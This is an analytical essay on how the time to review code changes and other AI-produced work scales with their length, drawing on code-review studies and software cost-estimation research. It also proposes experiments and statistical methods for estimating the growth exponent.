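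Reviews of changes with 601 to 800 lines took about twice as long as reviews of changes a tenth that size (61 to 80 lines). This gives an average exponent of 0.30, close to the estimate from GitHub. Although duration rose with length, a straight line through the individual reviews explained only 2.9 per cent of the variation in duration, because reviews of similar size differed in duration and a straight line fits the relationship poorly.

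The study also found that as changes got larger, a smaller share of the invited reviewers took part, and those who did wrote fewer comments per 100 lines. The drop in comments levelled off above about 600 lines. Witter dos Santos and Nunes suggest that large changes put reviewers off because a useful contribution takes longer. They could not check whether reviewers read large changes faster or had less to comment on, because the company did not record time spent on reviews.

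Coordination could account for part of the slope. Reviews took considerably longer when they involved more teams or more cities, partly because teams had different priorities and disagreements could be escalated to managers. If large changes tended to affect several teams' code, review duration would rise with size even if each person's reading time did not. Measuring durations at a company with one team might give a lower exponent.

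### Hours logged at Cisco

The study at Cisco came closer to measuring review time itself. Smart Bear, which sold the review software, reported in CM Crossroads that 50 developers checked every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. They carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. For each review, the software recorded the number of lines reviewed, the person-hours spent and the defects found.

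Smart Bear published recommended limits for code review, not an estimate of how review time grows with the size of a change. It advises reviewers to take on at most 200 to 400 lines at once, read no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the 400-line limit, although a few very large changes may have raised the average.

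The recommendations imply that review time grows linearly with the number of lines when the standard of checking stays fixed. The article says to expect reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour and new code to contain at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines. At those rates, finding every defect takes an hour for 300 lines and ten hours, spread over several sessions, for 3,000 lines.

A reviewer who stopped after 90 minutes would instead find about 22 of the 150 defects in the longer change, or 15 per cent. Cisco's records are consistent with that pattern, since reviewers found far fewer defects per line in reviews of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers became less effective as they faced more code.

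Large changes may also have already contained fewer defects per line, and the study had no independent count of the defects that reviewers missed. Smart Bear had a commercial interest in promoting small, frequent reviews with its software. The study also found that inspection speeds varied widely even when the code authors, reviewers, files and review sizes were similar, which is a reason not to rely on any single reading rate.

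### After coding agents arrive

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses the largest dataset for comparing review times before and after AI coding agents arrived. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The paper compares firms that adopted agents at different times, assuming that without agents they would have followed similar paths. The data show that other aspects of the work changed besides the length of code changes, so comparing review times before and after adoption does not by itself give the exponent for how review time grows with length.

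The increases in lines and pull requests in the table come from the paper's August version, which covers 718 firms. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives that version's review figures. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the November version, which covers fewer firms but adds five months of data.

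| Change after firms adopt coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Lines per pull request (calculated from the rows above) | +6% | +6% |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

Pipeline Mag reports that the August version found no significant change in pull-request size, which is consistent with the 6 per cent increase in the table. If that increase alone had caused the rise in review time, the growth exponent would be more than 7. Adding 10 per cent more code would then double review time, which is implausible, so almost all of the rise must have another cause.

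The tasks did not become noticeably longer in human hours either. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each item on a firm's task list, and the average prediction did not change after firms adopted agents. The result covers ordinary tasks at these firms, so it provides little evidence about agents working alone for days.

Lower quality is one possible cause. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13 to about 25 per cent. That could explain the full 49 per cent increase only if pull requests that reviewers send back take nearly ten times as long as the rest. This is conceivable in calendar time, because a pull request may wait days for its author to correct it and then days for its reviewer to check the correction.

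Stricter rules may also have contributed. One engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages, the engineer told Chen and Stratton. The engineer's work had to wait for the only person allowed to approve it, who could look at it about once a week. Under that arrangement, a ten-line change and a 500-line change could easily take the same number of days to be approved.

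The November version separates the wait for a reviewer from what Woodruff calls active review. The wait grew by 60 per cent and active review by 59 per cent, so a longer queue can't be the whole explanation. But the records are timestamped events, so "active" review probably includes hours when the reviewer was doing something else or the author was making corrections.

Other data from the same period gives very different results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures for more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics. In those figures, teams that used AI heavily saw review time rise by 91 per cent and the average pull request grow by 154 per cent. If the increase in size accounted for all the extra time, the exponent would be 0.69.

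Jellyfish says its earlier research found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18 per cent more code. Combined with the 56 per cent rise in review time, that would imply an exponent of 2.7. The figures of 0.69, 2.7 and more than 7 all rest on the mistake of attributing to length the effects of everything that changed when agents arrived. A useful comparison would relate each pull request's size to its review time, among agent-written changes from the same firm and period.

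### An average ratio for other work

There is less data on review times for other kinds of AI-made work. GDPval reports averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a deliverable. Its tasks vary widely in length, but the averages don't show how review time grew with task length.

Estimating how review time grows with task length requires the length and review time of each task, because the averages alone can fit different growth exponents. For example, if a benchmark has two tasks that take a person 101 and 707 minutes, the average task length is 404 minutes. An average review time of 109 minutes would then be consistent with an exponent of zero (109 minutes for each review), one (27 and 191 minutes) or 1.5 (11 and 207 minutes).

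Kudrjavets and colleagues released their dataset of pull requests, so other researchers can fit a curve to individual changes, though only for elapsed time. Smart Bear's software recorded person-hours for every review, which would be more useful, but its article doesn't report the hours for individual reviews. Chen and Stratton's data is proprietary.

### Why recorded times can look flat

Suppose a 100-line change and a 1,000-line change both spend about a day in review. Both may have spent most of that day waiting in a queue, so the longer one could still have taken much more time to read. The reviewer may also have skimmed the longer change, or most of its extra 900 lines may be routine, such as code moved from one file to another.

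The table gives a worked example of each explanation. It assumes that every change waits 24 hours and that the reviewer spends 15 minutes on the 100-line change and catches 80 per cent of its errors, so the 100-line change takes 24.25 hours in total. For skimming, the share of errors caught comes from the search formula 1 − e^(−V/κ), with κ ten times as large for the longer change.

| Explanation | Active time for 1,000 lines | Elapsed time for 1,000 lines | Errors caught in 1,000 lines | Exponent for active time |
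|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue hides the reading | 150 minutes | 26.5 hours | 80% | 1 |
| Reviewer skims | 15 minutes | 24.25 hours | 15% | 0 |
| Extra lines are routine | 20 minutes | 24.3 hours | 80% | 0.12 |

The elapsed times differ by less than 10 per cent, far less than the usual variation between pull requests. A manager could not tell from the log whether longer changes take ten times the work, receive almost no scrutiny or are easy to check.

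Measuring active review time would separate the queue explanation from the others. A review tool could record how long each change is open on the reviewer's screen and pause the clock when the reviewer stops scrolling or typing. Comparing teams with different queues would also help. If reviewers open every change within an hour, the queue model predicts a total time of 1.25 hours for 100 lines and 3.5 hours for 1,000, an exponent of 0.45. If skimming or routine lines are the explanation, the relation would stay nearly flat even without a queue.

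Reviewers spend fewer minutes per line both when they skim and when the lines are routine, so time on screen cannot distinguish the two. Comments cannot either, because reviewers leave few on code that they skimmed or code that is obviously fine. The falling comment density in the study by Witter dos Santos and Nunes and the falling defect density at Cisco therefore fit either explanation.

There is good evidence that many large changes are partly routine. Kudrjavets and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 pull requests that were statistical outliers in size. Of these, 25 were major reorganisations that moved or renamed code, 12 copied existing changes to older versions, 8 updated outside software, 6 merged branches and 4 removed unused code. Much of the content in these 55 was probably not new. Another 31 added new code, which a reviewer would have more reason to read closely.

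These large changes can dominate any average based on lines. In this case, 1.2 per cent of the pull requests accounted for 76 per cent of changed lines. If reviewers approve a million moved lines in a few minutes, their average reading speed will look impossibly fast even if they read new code carefully. Researchers should therefore count new, moved and generated lines separately and check which count best predicts active time.

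Evidence of skimming is harder to interpret. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they also did so in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviews instead became slower and drew more comments. Neither comparison shows whether reviewers skim long changes more than short ones.

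Researchers could test that directly by planting known errors in the new code of short and long changes, using the same kinds of error and the same number per 100 new lines in both. Before the code went into use, they would remove any planted errors that reviewers had missed. If reviewers caught 80 per cent in both, a low exponent for active time would reflect a real saving. If they caught 80 per cent in short changes and 15 per cent in long ones, the saving would come from checking less carefully.

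Counting the bugs that users report later is a weaker test. Woodruff says the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. That is reassuring about the firms' overall output, but there might have been more bad code and reviewers caught more of the errors, or users might not yet have found the errors that reviewers missed. To tell whether longer changes received weaker reviews, researchers would also need to link each bug report to the change that caused the bug.

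## How a study could estimate the exponent

Planted errors can show whether reviewers keep to the same standard on long work, but a study also has to turn the recorded times into an exponent. The usual method is to take logarithms of review time and task length and fit a straight line. The power law T = cL^k becomes

ln T = ln c + k ln L

so the slope of the line is the growth exponent k. If review time doesn't follow a power law, the slope depends on which lengths the study happens to include.

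Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes of setup, two minutes to check each unit of work, and extra time to compare units with each other, which grows as the square of the length:

T = 30 + 2L + 0.01L²

| Units | Review time (minutes) | Average exponent since the row above | Local exponent | Minutes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | – | 0.43 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 330 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 12,030 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 12.0 |

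For the same reviewer working in the same way, a study would report sublinear growth if its tasks ranged from 10 to 100 units and superlinear growth if they ranged from 100 to 1,000. The local exponent rises above one at about 55 units, where setup and comparisons each take 30 minutes.

A study that covers the whole range can still underestimate review time for long tasks if it fits a single straight line. A line fitted to the three log times has a slope of 1.19 and explains 97 per cent of their variation. For a task of 10,000 units, it predicts about 138,500 minutes of review, while the formula gives just over a million.

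### The dispute over software projects

Software researchers have argued for decades about a similar exponent, which relates the effort of building a program to its size. In COCOMO, a cost model that Barry Boehm published in 1981, the exponent was 1.05, 1.12 or 1.20 depending on the kind of project, according to *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (Boehm, Clark and colleagues, 1995). The 1995 paper attributes exponents above one mainly to communication between more people and the work of fitting more parts together. On small projects, work that doesn't grow with project size, such as adapting tools, can lower the exponent.

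The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a later version of the model, in which the exponent ranges from 0.91 to 1.226 depending on five ratings, including how familiar the product is and how well the people involved work together. For a program of 100,000 lines, the two extremes give estimates of 194 and 832 person-months. If review is similar, two firms could correctly measure different exponents.

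Many other studies found exponents below one. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that each organisation has a most productive project size. Effort per unit of software falls up to that size and rises beyond it. The reviewer in the example is most productive at 55 units, where review takes 3.1 minutes per unit. Banker and Kemerer found that the most productive size varied widely between environments, so a dataset that pools several organisations can mix projects below one organisation's most productive size with projects above another's. A later analysis of 11 datasets, *Evidence on economies of scale in software development* (Banker, Chang and Kemerer, 1994), found both economies and diseconomies of scale.

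Kitchenham (2002), in *The question of scale economies in software*, asked why researchers could not resolve this disagreement. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, still saw no consensus.

### How regression produced the disagreement

In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of 12 studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of the exponents were below one, although most practitioners seem to believe that effort grows faster than size. Jørgensen and Kitchenham say part of the explanation is statistical.

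Random errors in recorded size flatten the fitted line, an effect called attenuation. The fitted exponent is the true one multiplied by the reliability of the size measure, which is the share of the variation in recorded log size that comes from real differences in size. A reliability of 0.8 turns a true exponent of 1.0 into 0.8. Jørgensen and Kitchenham simulated 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, added random errors of about 10 per cent to both, and got an exponent of 0.80. The drop was this large because the true sizes ranged only from 100 to 200 units. Over a hundredfold range, the same errors would lower the exponent only to 0.99.

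They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting size from effort. The slope was again 0.80, which implies that effort grows as size to the power 1/0.80, or 1.25. The same projects therefore showed economies of scale in the first regression and diseconomies in the second. The Shape of Code blog post *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) shows the same reversal in data from real projects.

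If independent random errors are the only problem, the true exponent lies between the two estimates. That range can be too wide to be useful when the variables are weakly correlated. For the GitHub pull requests, the estimated exponent for time to merge was about 0.27, and the reverse regression would give nearly 4.

Excluding projects based on their effort lowers the estimated exponent further. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham dropped the quarter of simulated projects with the least effort, the exponent fell from 0.80 to 0.55. Dropping the quarter with the most effort as well reduced it to 0.32. Selecting projects by size did not add to the bias. Discarding reviews under ten minutes as trivial and reviews over a week as outliers would bias a review study in the same way.

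The estimated exponent also depends on the control variables. In one dataset that Jørgensen and Kitchenham reanalysed, the exponent was 0.94 with size alone and 0.71 when the regression included each project's duration. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, found an exponent of 0.73 for 64 projects. It fell to 0.39 when they added team size, which they had for 54 of the projects.

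Both exponents that Briand and colleagues found could be right, because they measure different things. Larger programs tend to need larger teams, and larger teams spend more time communicating. The lower exponent describes how effort grows with program size when team size stays the same. Similarly, if longer AI work needs more reviewers, a study of total review time should not control for the number of reviewers, because that would remove part of the growth it is meant to measure.

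### Assigning lengths at random

Jørgensen and Kitchenham recommend randomised experiments with fixed sizes, because the researchers then know each size almost exactly and other influences average out. For review time, a study could recruit 40 reviewers and give each of them five finished pieces of AI work between 10 and 1,000 units long. It would divide that range into five equal parts on a logarithmic scale and give each reviewer one piece from each part, in random order.

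Assigning tasks to reviewers at random prevents a common distortion, in which differences in reviewers' speed are mistaken for an effect of task length. Suppose everyone's review time grows linearly with length, but senior staff work twice as fast as juniors. If a firm gives seniors all its 1,000-unit tasks and juniors all its 10-unit tasks, an estimate from its records would put the exponent at 0.85 instead of 1. Giving each reviewer tasks of several lengths also lets the researchers compare reviewers with themselves, so it matters less that some people are always slow.

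The pieces should be similar apart from their length. One way is to have the same agent do nested versions of a project, such as a refund function, the payment module that contains it and the whole shop. No reviewer should see two versions of the same project, because reviewing the first would speed up the second.

Keeping assurance fixed is harder because reviewers decide for themselves when to stop. Suppose they spend 15 minutes on a 100-line change and find 80 per cent of the planted errors, then spend an hour on a 1,000-line change and find 47 per cent. The raw times give an exponent of 0.60. The search formula 1 − e^(−V/κ) implies that finding 80 per cent of the errors in the longer change would have taken 150 minutes, which gives an exponent of 1.

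That correction depends on the formula being right. The researchers could avoid needing the correction by having the review software record when the reviewer finds each planted error and end the review once the reviewer has found four out of five. Reviewers would not know the target or the number of errors, and they would lose money for false alarms so that they don't flag everything.

The planted errors need the same mix of types at every length. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, but only 44 to 67 per cent of other types, across tests that allowed one to nine lookups. If the long pieces had more of the easy type, reviewers would reach the target sooner and the exponent would be too low. Some errors should also be visible only by comparing distant parts of the work, because otherwise a reviewer could ignore dependencies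 and still reach the target. Lijo adds that reviewers may find planted errors more easily than natural ones, so the absolute times could be too short even if the exponent is right.

The study should log active time, because elapsed time would be misleading for the same reasons as in code-review records. It should also not limit how long a review can take. With an eight-hour limit, the reviewer in the first example would record 480 minutes for 1,000 units instead of 12,030, which would lower the average exponent between 100 and 1,000 units from 1.56 to 0.16.

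Long reviews make such a study time-consuming. The 200 reviews would take about 1,500 hours if each takes 30 minutes plus two minutes per unit, or about 5,200 hours if review time follows the curve with the squared term. Jørgensen and Kitchenham warn that experiments can cover only limited sizes and may provide little information about larger projects.

### Changing one condition at a time

Even a precise exponent wouldn't explain why review time grows as it does. To find out, researchers can change one condition while keeping length constant. The table gives the predicted review time for a 200-unit piece, with and without the squared term for comparisons between units.

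| Condition | Setup and steady checking only (minutes) | With comparisons between units (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, whole piece | 430 | 830 |
| Ten reviewers, one part each | 700 | 740 |
| One reviewer, ten separate parts | 430 | 470 |
| One reviewer, setup already done | 400 | 800 |

Splitting the piece among ten reviewers adds 270 minutes if only setup matters, but saves 90 minutes if comparisons matter too. The saving is real only if the reviewers still catch errors that span two parts, which is another reason to plant some errors of that kind.

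A more direct test of dependencies would use two versions of the same 200-step piece. In one, each calculation takes its inputs from a fixed table, and in the other, from many earlier calculations. The linear model predicts equal review times, while the dependency model predicts that the second version will take longer. The researchers would have to make sure that each step is equally difficult in both versions, perhaps by first timing people on single steps.

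Repeat reviews of a familiar system, on both short and long pieces, would show whether familiarity reduces setup or the time per unit.

Changing the error tolerance would show whether reviewers are sampling. The researchers could tell half the reviewers that the client accepts errors in 1 per cent of entries, and the other half that a single error makes the work useless. In a long file, reviewers who sample sensibly would read about 300 entries if they were in the first group and nearly all the entries if they were in the second. Reviewers would have to be free to choose when to stop.

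A study can also vary the payment for finding errors. If doubling it makes reviewers spend much longer on long pieces but not on short ones, they had probably been stopping early on the long ones, so ordinary records would understate the exponent.

Liang expects automatic checks to reduce total human effort without changing its exponent, because someone still has to specify the novel decisions. Checking time alone, however, could become the same for tasks of any length. A study could test this by giving half the reviewers a set of automated tests at every task length.

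### Fitting the curve

When setup takes a noticeable amount of time, the statistical model should include it explicitly:

T = a + bL^k

For a reviewer who takes 30 minutes plus two minutes per unit, the average exponent between 10 and 1,000 units is 0.80. The model with a separate term for setup time would recover the true k of 1, but only with data on short tasks. If the shortest piece had 100 units, setup would be at most 13 per cent of any review, and ordinary variation between reviews could easily hide it. Researchers could also measure setup directly by logging when the reviewer finishes the brief and opens the work, although some learning continues after that.

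Because each reviewer contributes several reviews, the analysis should use a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall trend and each reviewer's departure from it:

ln T = α + u + (k + v) ln L + e

Here α sets the general level of review time, u is how slow a particular reviewer is, v is how much that reviewer's exponent differs from the average k, and e is the remaining scatter. This version leaves out setup for simplicity, but a model that includes it can also use u and v.

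Treating the reviews as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers and 15 tasks each, in which a tool's effect varied between workers. When the calculation resampled individual tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 88 per cent of the time. Resampling whole workers raised this to 91 per cent. A method that left out one worker at a time and allowed for the small number of workers reached 95 per cent.

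A study also has to choose between estimating typical and average review time. A regression on log time estimates how the geometric mean, a measure of typical review time, grows with task length. A manager budgeting hours needs the ordinary average, which a few very slow reviews can raise. Suppose typical review time grows linearly, but the standard deviation of log time rises from 0.5 for 10-unit tasks to 1.0 for 1,000-unit tasks. If log times are normally distributed, average review time grows with an exponent of about 1.08.

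Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood estimates average review time directly. Poisson regression was developed for counts, but it also works for minutes. It fits the curve so that the differences between actual and predicted minutes balance out, whereas the log regression balances differences in log time. It can also include reviews that took zero minutes, which the log regression can't because zero has no logarithm. But long reviews influence it more than they influence the log regression, so a single 200-hour review could change the result considerably.

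Lijo's reanalysis of METR's trial with 16 developers shows that the choice of method can change the estimate. Log regression gives a 19 per cent slowdown with AI tools, while the Poisson method gives 24 per cent from the same 246 tasks. The difference comes mainly from the wider spread of task times when developers could use AI. A review study should report the exponents from both methods and say which one a forecast uses.

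Some reviewers will give up before they reach the detection target. Their times are censored, meaning the researchers know only that the full review would have taken longer. Dropping these reviews would remove mostly slow ones and lower the estimated exponent, as in Jørgensen and Kitchenham's simulation. A survival model, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, can include each unfinished review as a minimum time. Standard survival models assume that reviewers who quit would have taken about as long as those who carried on with similar pieces. That is doubtful if people quit because they are struggling, so the study should pay reviewers enough to finish.

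Attenuation remains a problem if the study measures length in human hours. If task lengths span a hundredfold range, reliability falls to 0.8 only when the recorded hours are typically wrong by a factor of nearly two. Errors that large are plausible for a task that only one person has attempted, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If several people do each task, the researchers can estimate the reliability and divide the fitted exponent by it.

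The Shape of Code recommends SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the lengths, measures how much the slope falls, and extrapolates back to the slope without noise. SIMEX requires an estimate of how noisy the original lengths were, and the post used 10 per cent, a figure it describes as "picked out of thin air". Jørgensen and Kitchenham warn that corrections based on wrong assumptions can make the bias worse.

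### How many reviews

The precision of the exponent depends on the number of reviews n, the residual spread s in log time, and the spread of the lengths s_L, which is the standard deviation of log length. For independent reviews, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about

± 1.96 × s / (s_L × √n)

The table assumes that task lengths are evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale and that the residual spread is 0.8. With that spread, review time typically differs from the fitted line's prediction by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. In METR's trial, the spread was 0.60 to 0.66 after allowing for the developers' own forecasts.

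| Range of lengths | Interval with 200 reviews | Reviews needed for ±0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | ±0.28 | about 2,200 |
| Tenfold | ±0.17 | about 800 |
| Hundredfold | ±0.08 | about 200 |
| Thousandfold | ±0.06 | about 90 |

With a fourfold range of task lengths, a study that measured an exponent of 1 could not rule out 0.75 or 1.25. Widening the range to hundredfold improves precision as much as collecting 11 times as many reviews. Using elapsed time as the measure of review time would undo much of that gain. Among GitHub pull requests of similar size, the spread in log time to merge is about 2.1, which would widen the hundredfold interval to ±0.22.

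The intervals also widen if the exponent varies between reviewers. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval for 40 reviewers with five reviews each goes from ±0.08 to ±0.11. Detecting small departures from linear growth takes far more data. A study would need more than 1,100 independent reviews over a hundredfold range to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an exponent of 1.05, COCOMO's lowest original value, from exactly 1.

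Putting half the reviews at each end of the hundredfold range would narrow the interval to ±0.05, but the study could not detect a change in the exponent between them. If task lengths are spread evenly, researchers can fit the lower and upper halves of the range separately. The difference between the two exponents then has an interval of about ±0.33, which is narrow enough to detect the change from 0.81 to 1.56 in the first example, but not a change from 0.9 to 1.1.

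### Predicting long tasks

Models that fit the same data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Briand and colleagues compared a linear model, a power law and two curves with squared terms. The squared terms added nothing significant, and the linear model explained 41 per cent of the variation and the power law 42 per cent. For 100,000 lines of code, the linear model predicts 38,800 hours of work and the power law 32,300. For a million lines, the linear model predicts 330,000 hours and the power law 173,000.

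Briand and colleagues also tested whether either model's predictions improved the other model. When size was the only predictor, neither did. The test favoured the power law when they added team size and other project characteristics, but they had complete data for only 40 projects. An earlier study by Hu had favoured a quadratic curve. Briand and colleagues objected that Hu's study pooled datasets that measured size differently and did not check for outliers.

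A better test for forecasting is to fit each model to the shorter tasks and compare its predictions with the actual review times for the longest ones. Holding out a random selection of tasks would be inadequate, because most of them would fall within the range of lengths used for fitting.

In the first example, a power law and a straight line with a setup cost can both fit 51 minutes at 10 units and 330 minutes at 100 exactly. For 1,000 units, the power law predicts 2,135 minutes and the straight line 3,120, but the true figure is 12,030. Neither model accounts for the time spent comparing units with each other, which is less than a third of the total at 100 units and more than four-fifths at 1,000.

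The held-out tasks don't have to be that long. At 300 units, the power law predicts 804 minutes and the straight line 950, but the review takes 1,530. With a spread of 0.8, 40 independent reviews would give the typical time to within about 28 per cent. That would be enough to reject both models if the short reviews gave precise estimates of their curves. The 40 reviews would take about 1,000 hours, compared with 8,000 hours if the tasks were 1,000 units long.
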